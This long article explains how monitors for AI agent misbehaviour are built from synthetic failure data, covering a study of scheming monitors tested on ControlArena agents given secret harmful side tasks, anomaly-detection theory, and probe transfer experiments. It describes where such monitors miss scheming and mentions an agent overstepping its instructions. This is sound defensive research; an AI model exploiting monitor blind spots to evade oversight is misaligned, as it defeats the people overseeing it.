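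Instructions to the filter can't make up for failures that the generator never produces. When Storf and colleagues compared ways of improving a monitor, they ran each monitor on the same model that had generated its training runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro for STRIDE and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Gloom. Each monitor may therefore have applied the same notion of scheming that shaped its training runs.

### Transfer to real environments

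The test runs provide a check on this, because they came in equal parts from three agents (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and a program rather than another model confirmed the scheming. The 7,500 runs came from ControlArena, an open-source collection of environments, with 1,500 from each of five settings. BashBench involves command-line work, RogueEval involves code that runs or evaluates a language model, and a third setting involves configuring cloud services. The other two, AgentDojo and SHADE Arena, contain office tasks such as handling email and calendars.

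The researchers scored their monitors by partial AUROC. If D(f) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate f, then

partial AUROC = (1 / 0.2) · ∫ D(f) df, with f running from 0 to 0.2.

This is the average detection rate over that range. Random scoring gives 0.1 because D(f) = f.

To do well on this measure, a monitor has to rank runs finely. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial AUROC was about 0.27 when it answered only yes or no, 0.495 when five such answers were averaged, and 0.905 when it gave a single score from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no answer gives blatant and faintly suspicious runs the same score, so a reviewer can't choose to look at only the worst ones.

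To build their monitors, Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three language models. Language models wrote 12 of the prompts, and the researchers wrote the other 3. The combination that did best on Gloom scored 0.853 on the test runs, and the one that did best on STRIDE scored 0.866. Prompts that ranked higher on synthetic runs usually ranked higher on the test runs too. The exception was the best Gloom prompt, which did slightly worse than the median one, though the difference was within the margin of error.

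A score of 0.866 doesn't show how well the monitor performs under a strict false-alarm limit. The detection rate can't exceed 1 or fall as the false-alarm rate rises, so the score implies a detection rate of at least (0.866 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 46%, at 25% false alarms. The real figure is probably well above this minimum. But at 1% false alarms, the score doesn't guarantee any detections, and a limit that low matters when one run in 1,000 fails.

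### Overfitting to the generator

Storf and colleagues then tried to improve the best prompts. In one method, a person examined the runs that the monitor misjudged and found other monitors that had judged them correctly. The person wrote five versions of the prompt using those monitors' reasoning, ranging from a gentle hint to a strict rule, kept the best, and repeated the process up to three times. The researchers also used two automatic optimizers. One has a language model diagnose errors and rewrite the prompt, and the other searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples.

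Human refinement on STRIDE was the only attempt that did significantly better than the simple search. The others made no clear difference or made the monitor worse. When a person refined the best Gloom prompt, its score rose on Gloom's own runs but not on the test runs. From reading the results, the researchers concluded that this extra work increasingly exploited quirks of the synthetic data.

One automatically optimized prompt that the researchers print as an example shows how this might happen. It contains separate advice for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment. This advice could help in judging synthetic runs on those subjects, but none of the five test settings centers on content moderation or recruitment.

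Specific errors are also hard to correct through prompts. Telling a monitor to be more suspicious when an agent deletes files may help it catch one scheming run but also raise its scores for honest runs. Storf and colleagues found that fixing one type of mistake often caused another, and that after three rounds further corrections did more harm than good.

Scores still vary slightly within the plateau. In an appendix, the researchers list test scores of 0.735 for a minimal prompt, 0.863 and 0.889 for prompts that the search selected, and 0.895 for a prompt that a person had refined from the minimal one using Gloom. These figures differ somewhat from those in the main results, but they also indicate that finding a decent prompt matters much more than polishing it. Choosing among 15 prompts requires synthetic runs that are right about large differences, while refining one prompt means trusting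 them on small differences, where a quirk of the generator can easily outweigh a real sign of scheming.

### Fine-tuning instead of prompting

If prompts are too imprecise, fine-tuning might work better, because it can adjust a model's judgment of particular cases. Storf and colleagues tested this on an open model, Kimi K2.6, because the companies that offer fine-tuning of leading closed models screen out training data about scheming. They fine-tuned the model on all 2,000 synthetic runs, with a target score of 1 for benign runs and 10 for scheming ones.

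The best of the 15 prompts raised Kimi's partial AUROC by 0.19 over an untuned baseline. Fine-tuning reached 0.907, within the margin of error of the best prompt's score, and neither human refinement nor automatic optimization did significantly better. The results by setting show where the monitors still had trouble:

| Version of Kimi K2.6 | BashBench | AgentDojo | Cloud configuration | RogueEval | SHADE Arena |
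|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.977 | 0.731 | 0.922 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| Best of 15 prompts | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Human refinement | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.788 | 0.739 |
| Automatic optimization | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.737 | 0.826 |

Three of the settings leave little room for improvement. Most of the remaining errors come from RogueEval and SHADE Arena, where the methods differ by about ten points or more and none is best on both. Storf and colleagues consider the methods essentially tied within each setting, allowing for noise. The methods could still have real differences on the hard cases, even with similar overall scores. The SHADE Arena scores also exclude the 45% of runs that exceeded this experiment's length limit. Those runs are probably harder than average, so Kimi's scores aren't comparable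 with the closed models' scores.

The experiment was small, and the researchers describe it as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. They had to train very gently because the only target scores were 1 and 10. At the highest learning rate they tried, the model soon gave one of those two scores to 87% of the runs it was checked on, which destroyed the fine-grained ranking needed for a high partial AUROC. Training toward intermediate scores might avoid this.

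Martin and Roger had more success with fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 models on ControlArena runs from AgentDojo and RogueEval, which improved detection on BashBench and cloud configuration. Surprisingly, training only on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks, with no agent runs, produced 75% of that improvement. Adding these conversations to the agent runs also helped, even when conversations outnumbered runs 14 to 1.

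But these results don't contradict the plateau. Martin and Roger compared their fine-tuned models with the same models before training, not with the best of 15 prompts, so a prompt search might have produced some of the same gains. They also tested on BashBench and cloud configuration, two settings where even the untuned Kimi did well. It remains unclear whether fine-tuning on synthetic data would help in the two hard settings.

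Fine-tuning can also make a monitor worse at following its instructions. After Martin and Roger trained a model to recognize harmful requests, they showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. The model answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. A monitor trained to detect scheming could similarly keep applying an old definition after its developer revises it.

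### Why the scores level off

Storf and colleagues tested whether the differences between synthetic and real runs limit what a monitor can learn. They built a monitor with 1,000 ControlArena runs that they had kept out of the test set, using the same search over prompts and models, followed by one round of human refinement. The monitor scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors built on synthetic runs, even though its training runs came from the same environments as the test.

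This is good evidence that the mismatch isn't the only cause of the plateau, but it could still contribute. The 1,000 runs covered only some of the five settings, so parts of the test were unfamiliar to this monitor too. A search over a few prompts may also be unable to benefit from better data. Fine-tuning can make fuller use of it, and in Martin and Roger's experiment, training on synthetic conversations alone gave only three quarters of the improvement that training on agent runs did. Those conversations weren't agent runs, however, so the gap may overstate what a monitor would lose by training on STRIDE or Gloom.

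STRIDE and Gloom also led to similar plateaus despite producing very different runs, which makes it less likely that a quirk of either generator caused them. Storf and colleagues suspect a broader limit on what a monitor can infer from an agent's actions. In a separate comparison, monitors that could also read the agent's private reasoning caught some cases in which the secret task was evident in the reasoning but not in the tool calls. More training on actions alone would not make such cases easy to detect. A limit of this kind explains the results better than mismatch alone, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap in the two hard settings a better monitor could close.

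### Failures on assignment

The test runs are more realistic than the synthetic ones, but their agents schemed because the researchers assigned them a harmful side task. An agent that developed a hidden goal on its own might choose different actions or act only when it saw a good opportunity.

Storf and colleagues also excluded about 49% of the runs with an assigned side task because the agent hadn't completed it. They couldn't reliably tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the task. The test therefore measures only how well monitors detect successful scheming.

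The benign runs have a related problem, because Storf and colleagues labeled every run without a side task as benign, regardless of what the agent did. If an agent in one of those runs had overstepped its instructions on its own, as the agents in Anthropic's log did, a monitor's flag would have counted as a false alarm.

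## What a classifier learns from manufactured anomalies

Models trained on injected failures often do worse on organic ones, and basic probability explains part of the gap. A classifier trained to separate healthy examples from injected failures measures how much more an input resembles one group than the other, not how unusual the input is. An organic failure that looks like neither group can therefore score as perfectly healthy.

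### The ratio behind the score

Suppose a monitor reads a single number x from each run. Let h₁(x) be the density of healthy runs at x, meaning how thickly they cluster there, and let h₂(x) be the density of injected failures. If a share s of the training examples is healthy, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example at x is healthy:

P(healthy | x) = s·h₁(x) / (s·h₁(x) + (1 − s)·h₂(x)).

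This exceeds one half exactly when

h₁(x) / h₂(x) > (1 − s) / s.

The best possible classifier therefore depends on x only through the ratio h₁/h₂. Changing the mix of training examples or the false-alarm budget changes the cutoff but not the ratio. More data or a larger network brings a trained classifier closer to that ratio.

Let x be the time the invoice agent takes to finish, rescaled so that healthy runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). A generator injects tool errors that make the agent retry, so the failed runs are slow and follow N(4,1). With equal numbers of each,

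h₁(x) / h₂(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

The ratio equals 1 at x = 2, so the monitor flags every run slower than that. It catches 98% of the injected failures and flags 2% of healthy runs.

Suppose the agent makes up the amounts without opening any invoices and finishes very early, at x = −4. Only about one healthy run in 30,000 is that fast. Yet the ratio at −4 is exp(24), or about 26 billion, so the monitor classifies the run as healthy with near certainty. It scores this run as much safer than an average healthy one, whose ratio is about 3,000.

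A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the ratio falls steadily as x rises. Any threshold that flags a run at −4 also flags every slower run, including more than 99.99% of healthy runs.

### Random noise as a stand-in for unknown failures

One remedy, which requires no real failures, is to generate random points, label them anomalous and train an ordinary classifier to distinguish them from healthy data. Practitioners had done this for years before *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) explained when it works. The paper defines anomalies as points where healthy data are not concentrated, meaning that the healthy density h₁ is at or below some level ρ. If the artificial anomalies come from a uniform distribution, their density h₂ is constant, so the ratio h₁/h₂ depends only on the healthy density. If healthy examples get a total weight of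 1/(1 + ρ) and artificial ones get the remaining ρ/(1 + ρ), the ideal classifier flags exactly the regions where the healthy density is below ρ.

But what counts as "unusual" depends on the distribution the noise is drawn from, and Steinwart and colleagues stress that choosing this reference distribution is part of defining an anomaly. Suppose runs can last from 1 to 1,000 seconds. Noise spread evenly over the seconds puts less than 1% of its points below 10 seconds, whereas noise spread evenly over the logarithm of the time puts a third of them there. The second version makes a monitor much more sensitive to suspiciously fast runs. They also warn that their justification applies only when the noise follows the chosen reference distribution and the classifier weights it properly. Other ways of making artificial anomalies may work badly.

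The same framework lets researchers compare detectors without labeled anomalies, by measuring how much healthy data each detector flags and how much of the noise it accepts as healthy. Steinwart and colleagues did this with 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarized in 12 measurements per hour. Their classifier did much better than a standard one-class method at nearly every density level. However, the test used uniform noise in place of intrusions, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would catch real ones. Steinwart and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class method, which does not assume a reference distribution.

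Noise can also supplement injected failures. Suppose 10% of the anomaly class in the invoice example is uniform noise between −10 and 10, which has a density of 1/20. At x = −4, the injected failures add almost nothing to h₂, and the noise adds 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.005. The healthy density there is 0.000134, so the ratio drops from 26 billion to about 0.027, and the monitor flags the run.

The next table gives the results for ideal classifiers with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%. The fast failures follow N(−4,1), and none appear in the training data.

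| Anomaly class in training | Runs flagged | Slow failures caught | Fast failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected slow failures only | x > 2.33 | 95% | 0% |
| 90% injected, 10% noise | x < −3.37 or x > 2.34 | 95% | 73% |
| Noise only | x < −2.58 or x > 2.58 | 92% | 92% |

Adding a little noise barely reduces accuracy on the slow failures and catches most of the fast ones. Using only noise treats both directions alike, which works best for the fast failures but is somewhat less accurate on the slow ones, which the developer knew about. These figures assume failures lie four standard deviations from healthy runs, and smaller shifts would be harder to catch with any of the three.

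### A theorem about the mixture

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, studied this kind of mixture in general. They rescale every measurement to lie between 0 and 1, so uniform noise has density 1, and define the anomaly class as

h₂ = m·h₋ + (1 − m),

where h₋ is the density of the known anomalies and m is their share of the class. With m = 0, this is the noise-only method. With m = 1, it is ordinary supervised training.

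The paper argues that training without noise causes two problems. One is the problem with the fast invoice run, which it illustrates with blood pressure. If all the known sick patients have high blood pressure, a classifier will judge a patient with dangerously low blood pressure to be healthy. Noise prevents this because h₂ can't fall below 1 − m, so the ratio can't become enormous where healthy examples are rare.

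The other problem is that the network has to learn the expected label at each point, with +1 for healthy and −1 for anomalous. If healthy examples and known anomalies occupy neighboring regions that do not overlap, the expected label jumps from +1 to −1 at the border. These networks compute continuous functions, which must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. Noise smooths the jump because it makes up a growing share of the examples as the healthy density fades toward the border, so the expected label falls gradually.

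This smoothness matters more for the proof than in practice. Without it, the proof's upper bound on the error becomes too loose to be informative, but the error itself can still be small, because two groups that don't overlap are often easy to separate.

With noise, they prove that the network's excess error, meaning how much more often it errs than the best possible classifier, is with high probability at most a constant times

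((log n)⁴ / n)^(α(q + 1) / (d + α(q + 2))).

Here n is the number of healthy examples, known anomalies or noise points, whichever is smallest, and d is the number of measurements. α is the smoothness of the target function, and q is larger when fewer examples fall in the ambiguous zone between the classes. The error bound shrinks to zero as n grows, at the fastest rate possible in general, apart from the logarithm.

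The theorem compares the network with the best classifier for separating healthy examples from the mixture. It gives no error rate for organic failures that follow some other distribution. It also offers little help when known anomalies are scarce, because with only 50 of them, adding a million noise points does not tighten the bound.

The bound can also shrink very slowly as data is added. If α and q are both 1, the exponent is 2/(d + 3). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound then takes 4 times as much data when each example has one measurement, and about 8 million times as much when each has 43, as in Dubey's telemetry. Real data are often simpler than this worst case.

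The experiments also did not use the networks described in the proof. For one dataset, the theory requires a network more than 10⁵¹ units wide with at least 18 layers. Lau and colleagues used a width of 678, and on that dataset their networks with eight or more hidden layers did no better than chance. Their experiments therefore test the idea of adding noise but do not test the theorem.

### Results on five datasets

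The datasets cover network attacks, thyroid disease, irregular heartbeats, defective products and harmful text. For the first four, Lau and colleagues trained on healthy data and one kind of anomaly. For harmful text, they used one source from each of five categories. They tested on 24 anomaly categories unseen in training and 7 seen in training. Adding noise improved an ordinary neural network classifier on 19 of the 24 unseen categories and 5 of the 7 seen ones.

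They scored the detectors by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. This averages the share of alarms that are real over all possible detection rates, so random scoring earns the share of anomalies in the test data. On network traffic, they also varied the amount of noise, which the table expresses as a multiple of the real training data:

| Attack | Random scoring | No noise | 0.001 times | Equal amount | 20 times |
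|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unknown) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.744 | 0.793 | 0.763 |
| Probing for weaknesses (unknown) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.503 |
| Remote access (unknown) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.609 | 0.553 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.298 |

Without noise, the classifier did worse than random on two of the unknown attacks. It tended to rank them as safer than ordinary traffic, just as the monitor in the invoice example preferred the fast failure to an average healthy run. About 70 noise points among 70,000 real examples were enough to fix most of this. Adding much more noise mainly hurt detection of the known attack, because the noise diluted the examples of it. Each figure averages only three runs, and some varied by 0.1 or more between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. (The table follows the published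 results in treating privilege escalation as the known attack, although the paper's text names remote access.)

Lau and colleagues also tested ABC, a classifier built around an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Without any noise, ABC scored higher on unknown attacks than the ordinary classifier did with noise, reaching 0.935 on denial of service and 0.900 on probing. But it scored only 0.226 on the known attack and did poorly on thyroid disease, so neither design is better overall.

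An obvious alternative is to combine a one-class detector, which checks whether an input resembles the training data at all, with a classifier that separates healthy inputs from known anomalies. Lau and colleagues built nine such combinations by multiplying the two scores, and all nine performed at chance on network attacks and harmful text. One problem is that the one-class detector treats known anomalies as familiar, so it groups them with healthy data instead of with other anomalies. The two models' scores may also have been too different to multiply sensibly.

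The most important warning for developers is that high validation scores don't show whether a classifier will catch unknown anomalies. On data set aside during training to check progress, scores for separating healthy data from known and synthetic anomalies were always high and usually perfect, even when the same classifier did badly on unknown anomalies, as often happened with harmful text. Uniform noise is easy to recognize because it looks nothing like real data, so a monitor can score perfectly on held-out noise and still miss other failures.

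### When labeled anomalies make a detector worse

Some detectors learn the structure of healthy data and use labeled anomalies only as extra guidance, so they might avoid the problem by relying on that structure. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* by training detectors with and without labeled anomalies.

In their clearest experiment, healthy examples were pictures of tops from a dataset of clothing images. The baseline, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place healthy examples near a fixed center and uses the distance from that center as its score. Its counterpart, Deep SAD, also pushes labeled anomalies away from the center. The training data contained 6,000 tops and, for Deep SAD, 600 anomalies. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of tops and measured the detection rate for every other kind of clothing:

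| Test images | No labeled anomalies | Trained on shirts | Trained on sneakers | Trained on both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
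| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training on shirts helped the detector find pullovers and coats but made it miss most of the boots, which it had nearly always caught before. The average detection rate for the eight kinds other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the shirts had made little difference.

Training on sneakers improved detection of other footwear and bags and did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how closely the labeled anomalies resemble the healthy examples, which here are tops. Shirts look much like tops, so the detector has to change its scoring a lot to separate them, which disturbs its scores for everything else. Sneakers look so different from tops that separating them requires little change.

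The same thing happened with misuse of radio frequencies. Training on one narrowband attack raised detection of another from almost nothing to 93%, but detection of two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack barely changed detection of the others. Ye and colleagues report similar trends across six detectors and three datasets.

These results matter for injected failures because developers are often most tempted to train on subtle ones. For example, if a monitor already catches an invoice agent that opens the same file forty times, a developer might inject small arithmetic errors instead. If the clothing results carry over, training on those errors could improve detection of similar mistakes but make the monitor worse at catching the repeated file opening.

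Mixing several kinds of anomaly helps, as the last column of the clothing table shows. Detection of boots and sandals recovered completely once the training anomalies included sneakers as well as shirts. But detection of trousers, which resemble neither, fell from 32% to 5%. It is also hard to predict which kinds a classifier will get worse at detecting. Bags and dresses are equally far from shirts by the researchers' measure of visual similarity, yet training on shirts improved detection of dresses and reduced detection of bags.

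Later experiments by Lau and colleagues, which included two of the same detectors, suggest that training with noise does not reliably help. It improved Deep SAD on only 9 of 24 unknown categories. It improved ABC on 18, but 14 of those were in the dataset of defective products. Noise made both detectors worse on most of the known categories. Lau and colleagues concluded that detectors based on autoencoders need more carefully designed anomalies. They compared training with and without noise but did not include versions trained on healthy data alone, so it is unclear whether noise would have prevented the losses that Ye and colleagues found.

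### Noise in many dimensions

The invoice example used one measurement, and its good results don't survive many more. Suppose the monitor reads d independent measurements, each following N(0,1) in healthy runs. The injected failures still differ from healthy runs only in duration, and the noise is uniform between −10 and 10 on every measurement. For a fast failure at −4 that is average in every other respect, an ideal classifier computes a ratio of about

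0.00335 · 7.98^d.

Each extra measurement multiplies the ratio by about 8, because the healthy density at its peak is 0.4 and the noise density is 0.05. The ratio rises from 0.027 with one measurement to 1.7 with three, so a classifier with a cutoff of 1 misses the failure again.

The developer can compensate up to a point by changing the threshold. With seven measurements, though, the fast failure has a ratio of about 6,900, compared with 3,300 for an average healthy run. Any threshold that flags the failure also flags more than half of all healthy runs. Raising the share of noise from 10% to 50% only delays the problem until the eighth measurement. Using noise alone would avoid it in theory, because the ideal classifier would rank runs by their healthy density. But the monitor would learn nothing from the injected failures, and it would have to estimate a density in many dimensions, which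 is hard.

The experimental results look more encouraging than this calculation. Noise helped on network traffic with 119 dimensions. It helped most consistently on images of products, each represented by 1,024 numbers, even though there were only 200 to 400 training images per product and a similar number of noise points. So few points can't come close to filling the space, because splitting each dimension in half gives 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes, nearly all of which would be empty.

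Real neural networks do not compute the exact ratio far from their data, so the benefit must come from how they extrapolate. A few random points may be enough to teach a network that healthy data occupy a small region and that anything outside it is suspect. Lau and colleagues offer some evidence that noise changes what the network learns. They plotted the network's internal representation of the traffic and found that unknown attacks formed clusters, some of them close to the known attack, but were more scattered when the network was trained without noise.

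Such extrapolation is hard to rely on, and it probably works best for anomalies that lie well away from healthy data. Harmful text may be hard to detect because it is still ordinary language, so a harmful sentence converted to a list of numbers is likely to be much closer to harmless sentences than to random numbers. Failures of language-model agents could have the same problem, since most of Dubey's telemetry features encode text and an invoice report with an invented amount reads like any other report.

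### Real data from elsewhere

Instead of random numbers, a developer can label a large collection of unrelated real data as anomalous, which is called outlier exposure. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with showing in 2019 that outlier exposure consistently beats training on healthy images alone across a range of image benchmarks. Even a simple classifier that separates healthy images from the collection is competitive on most image tasks.

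In the ratio, outlier exposure moves h₂ to where real images are. Random pixels almost never resemble a photograph, so a classifier can reject them by checking for crude statistical differences. But it has to learn something about cats to separate them from thousands of other photographs.

The exact collection of training outliers sometimes matters little. Researchers often test detectors on a set of small photographs in ten classes, treating one class as healthy and the other nine as anomalies. Earlier work used 80 million web images as the outliers, until the owners withdrew that collection because it contained offensive material. Liznerski and colleagues replaced it with photographs in 100 other classes, and the average AUROC went from 0.961 to 0.960. But the anomalies in this test are also everyday photographs, much like the outliers in both collections, so a detector can score well by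 learning what other photographs look like.

Liznerski and colleagues note that outliers can represent the anomalies poorly, especially when the healthy data are not natural images. Holiday photographs, for example, show little of how a circuit board might be scratched. They report that a modified Deep SVDD detector that also learns from anomalies depends less on the choice of outliers.

For agents, the closest equivalent would be to use other agents' runs as outliers. A monitor for the invoice agent could train against runs in which other agents book flights or answer customers. That might help it detect goal drift, since an agent that starts writing to suppliers is doing a different job. But the monitor could do well in training just by checking whether a run is about invoices, and it would then miss a misread decimal point.

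Unsorted runs from the same agent would prevent this shortcut. Suppose the developer has some runs that people have verified as healthy, and labels a large store of unchecked runs as anomalous. If a share π of the store failed, and those failures have density f, then h₂ = (1 − π)·h₁ + π·f, and

h₁ / h₂ = 1 / (1 − π + π·f/h₁).

The ratio falls as f/h₁ rises, so an ideal classifier would rank runs by their resemblance to organic failures, even though most of the runs labeled anomalous are healthy. The framework of Steinwart and colleagues allows a reference distribution like this one, which the developer can sample from but can't write down. However, if one run in 1,000 fails, a store of 100,000 runs contains only about 100 failures, and the classifier has to find what those failures have in common when about 99,900 healthy runs have the same label.

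## Which kinds of failure the generator covers

A generator can cover a failure mode it doesn't produce, because its examples of other modes may train the monitor to catch it. The invoice agent's monitor, if trained only on loops and garbled invoices, might still catch cascading tool errors, because an agent whose calls keep failing often repeats them, as a looping agent does. It probably won't catch invented amounts, which involve neither repetition nor garbled text.

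If training a monitor on some failure modes helps it detect others, a developer can generate a few modes and expect the monitor to catch the rest. Otherwise, every mode the developer forgets leaves a gap in the monitor's coverage. Counting the modes in the training data can't show whether training on one mode helps with others.

### Leaving out one kind at a time

To test whether a monitor can detect a kind of failure it wasn't trained on, developers usually remove one kind from the training data, retrain the monitor and test it on that kind. With the invoice agent's five failure modes, the developer would do this five times, leaving out a different mode each time.

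Two other monitors make the result easier to interpret. Training one on all five modes shows how much the removal lowered the score. Training the other only on the mode being tested shows how easy that mode is to learn directly. Without these comparisons, a low score could mean either that the monitor learned nothing useful from the other modes or that no training data would have helped.

The result also depends on how different the kinds are. *Rift* (2026) trained three probes to tell lies from honest answers, each on 12 facts about a single subject (geography, science or history). Every probe scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the two subjects it hadn't seen. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned the template. Testing on unseen subjects shows whether a probe depends on the subject it was trained on, but can't reveal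 that it depends on something all the subjects share.

### Probes for three concepts

In the single-author preprint *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used this test on activation probes for three concepts. A high-stakes probe flags conversations in which a lot could go wrong, a harmfulness probe flags replies that could hurt someone, and an instruction probe checks whether a reply did what the user asked.

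The instruction probe is the closest to a failure monitor, because each of its six test sets covers one kind of failure by the assistant: refusing a harmless request, answering from a stereotype, relying on an outdated document, repeating an earlier answer, contradicting a text it was given, or exaggerating what that text says. The other two concepts have four test sets each. The high-stakes sets contain chatbot conversations, medical records, dialogues between doctors and patients, and agents calling tools.

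The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations built from existing datasets. Checkervarty calls these real, to distinguish them from the training conversations that four language models wrote, although some of the real ones include template or rewritten replies. The probes read one middle layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. Checkervarty trained them on 10 to 590 generated conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and fitted a curve to the results:

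A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples. It rises from a floor L toward a level U, and k sets how steeply. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the AUROC has risen halfway from L to U, since the fraction equals ½ when n = m.

Instruction probes needed far more data than the others, with a median half-gain size of 164 examples, against 22 for both high-stakes and harmful probes. When the language models received a description of the kinds in the test sets, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes probes, but by between 0.076 and 0.208 for instruction probes.

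Perhaps each way of ignoring an instruction is harder to learn, or perhaps the different ways don't teach one another. To separate these explanations, Checkervarty tested probes on each kind after training them on that kind alone, on all the kinds mixed together, and on all the kinds except that one. The table gives medians, first for generated training examples and then for real ones:

| Concept and source of training examples | Half-gain size, own kind alone | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Gain kept without own kind |
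|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 76% |
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 67% |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 51% |

The numbers in the first column vary little, so a single kind is about as easy to learn under every concept. A high-stakes probe can learn about medical records almost as well from chatbot conversations and tool calls as from medical records. An instruction probe, however, learns much less about exaggeration from stereotyped answers. Checkervarty attributes most of the gap in data needs between instruction and the other concepts to this lack of transfer (79% of the gap on generated examples and 66% on real ones).

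Training on 7 to 11 generated examples of each kind gives a probe only half the gain. If k = 1, the probe needs nine times as many, or 63 to 99, to get 90% of the gain. For the mixed instruction set, the same calculation gives more than 1,000 examples.

Results also vary widely between kinds. Harmful probes keep a median of 90% of the gain, but only 35% on the kind in which the harmless reply is a refusal. A developer who relied on the median and left that kind out of the training examples would have a serious gap in the monitor's coverage. On one harmful kind, probes did better when trained on examples of the other kinds than on examples of that kind.

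Transfer can also work in only one direction. Among the real instruction examples, a probe trained only on unjustified refusals did little better than chance on the other five kinds of failure, but probes trained without refusals kept 85% of the gain on refusals. The refusals follow a template, so a probe can probably recognize them by their wording without learning to check whether the reply answers the question. A probe that has learned to check this from other examples can also recognize refusals. A failure that is easy to recognize may therefore be a poor choice for training.

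These results come from three concepts and mostly one type of probe, and the estimates for individual kinds of failure are very uncertain. The test was also not completely blind, because Checkervarty used real conversations from the same sources as the test sets, including the kind of failure that had been left out, to decide when to stop training on generated examples. This may have helped the probes somewhat on kinds they hadn't trained on.

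### From transfer to a budget

If the kinds don't teach one another, a mixed training set has to be larger. Let R be the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the right kind. When every kind teaches every other, R is 1. When none does and the set contains K kinds in equal numbers, only one example in K is useful, so R is K. Checkervarty estimates R with a straight line between these extremes:

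R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

T is the transfer AUROC, the score of a probe trained on one kind of failure and tested on the others. R is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when it is at chance (T = 0.5). The line has no fitted parameters.

For high-stakes probes, K = 4 and T is 0.98 on generated examples, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02, or about 1.1. For instruction probes, K = 6 and T is 0.59 on real examples, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, compared with a measured value of 4.7. The half-gain size for one kind is 17, and multiplying it by 5.1 gives an estimate of 87 mixed examples, fairly close to the measured 75.

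The rule does less well on generated instruction examples:

| Concept | T, generated | Rule | Measured R | T, real | Rule | Measured R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction | 0.80 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

For individual kinds of failure, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 cases on real examples and in 8 of 13 on generated ones. The largest miss was for assistants that repeat an earlier answer, where the rule gave 3.1 but the measured value on generated examples was 32.

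The rule puts the three concepts in the right order on both sources. Within the instruction concept, though, T had almost no correlation with how many examples each kind needed. The rule can therefore suggest that an instruction probe needs more examples than a high-stakes probe, but not which failure mode needs the most.

The poor result on generated examples matters because a developer with no real failures would have to calculate T from generated ones, which make every concept look more transferable. When Checkervarty took the probes trained on generated examples and tested them on the real test conversations rather than generated ones, the scores fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction. The generated kinds may resemble one another because the same language model wrote them all from one definition. A developer who runs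 the leave-one-out test only on generated failures should expect the result to be too optimistic.

### Kinds that are present only in name

Asking a language model for "diverse" examples doesn't guarantee that every kind appears. Checkervarty compared a general prompt, which described only the concept, with a detailed one that also described each kind of example in the test sets. With 590 training examples, the detailed prompt raised the average AUROC across the four generators from 0.71 to 0.84 for instruction and from 0.88 to 0.93 for high-stakes. It made almost no difference for harmful, which stayed at about 0.89.

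More examples can't reliably make up for a vague prompt. With one of the four language models, the instruction probe's AUROC peaked at 0.78 after 80 examples from the general prompt and fell to 0.71 after 590. Mixing examples from several language models didn't reliably help either. It improved high-stakes probes, but for instruction probes, one model's examples alone beat the four-model mixture on four of the six kinds.

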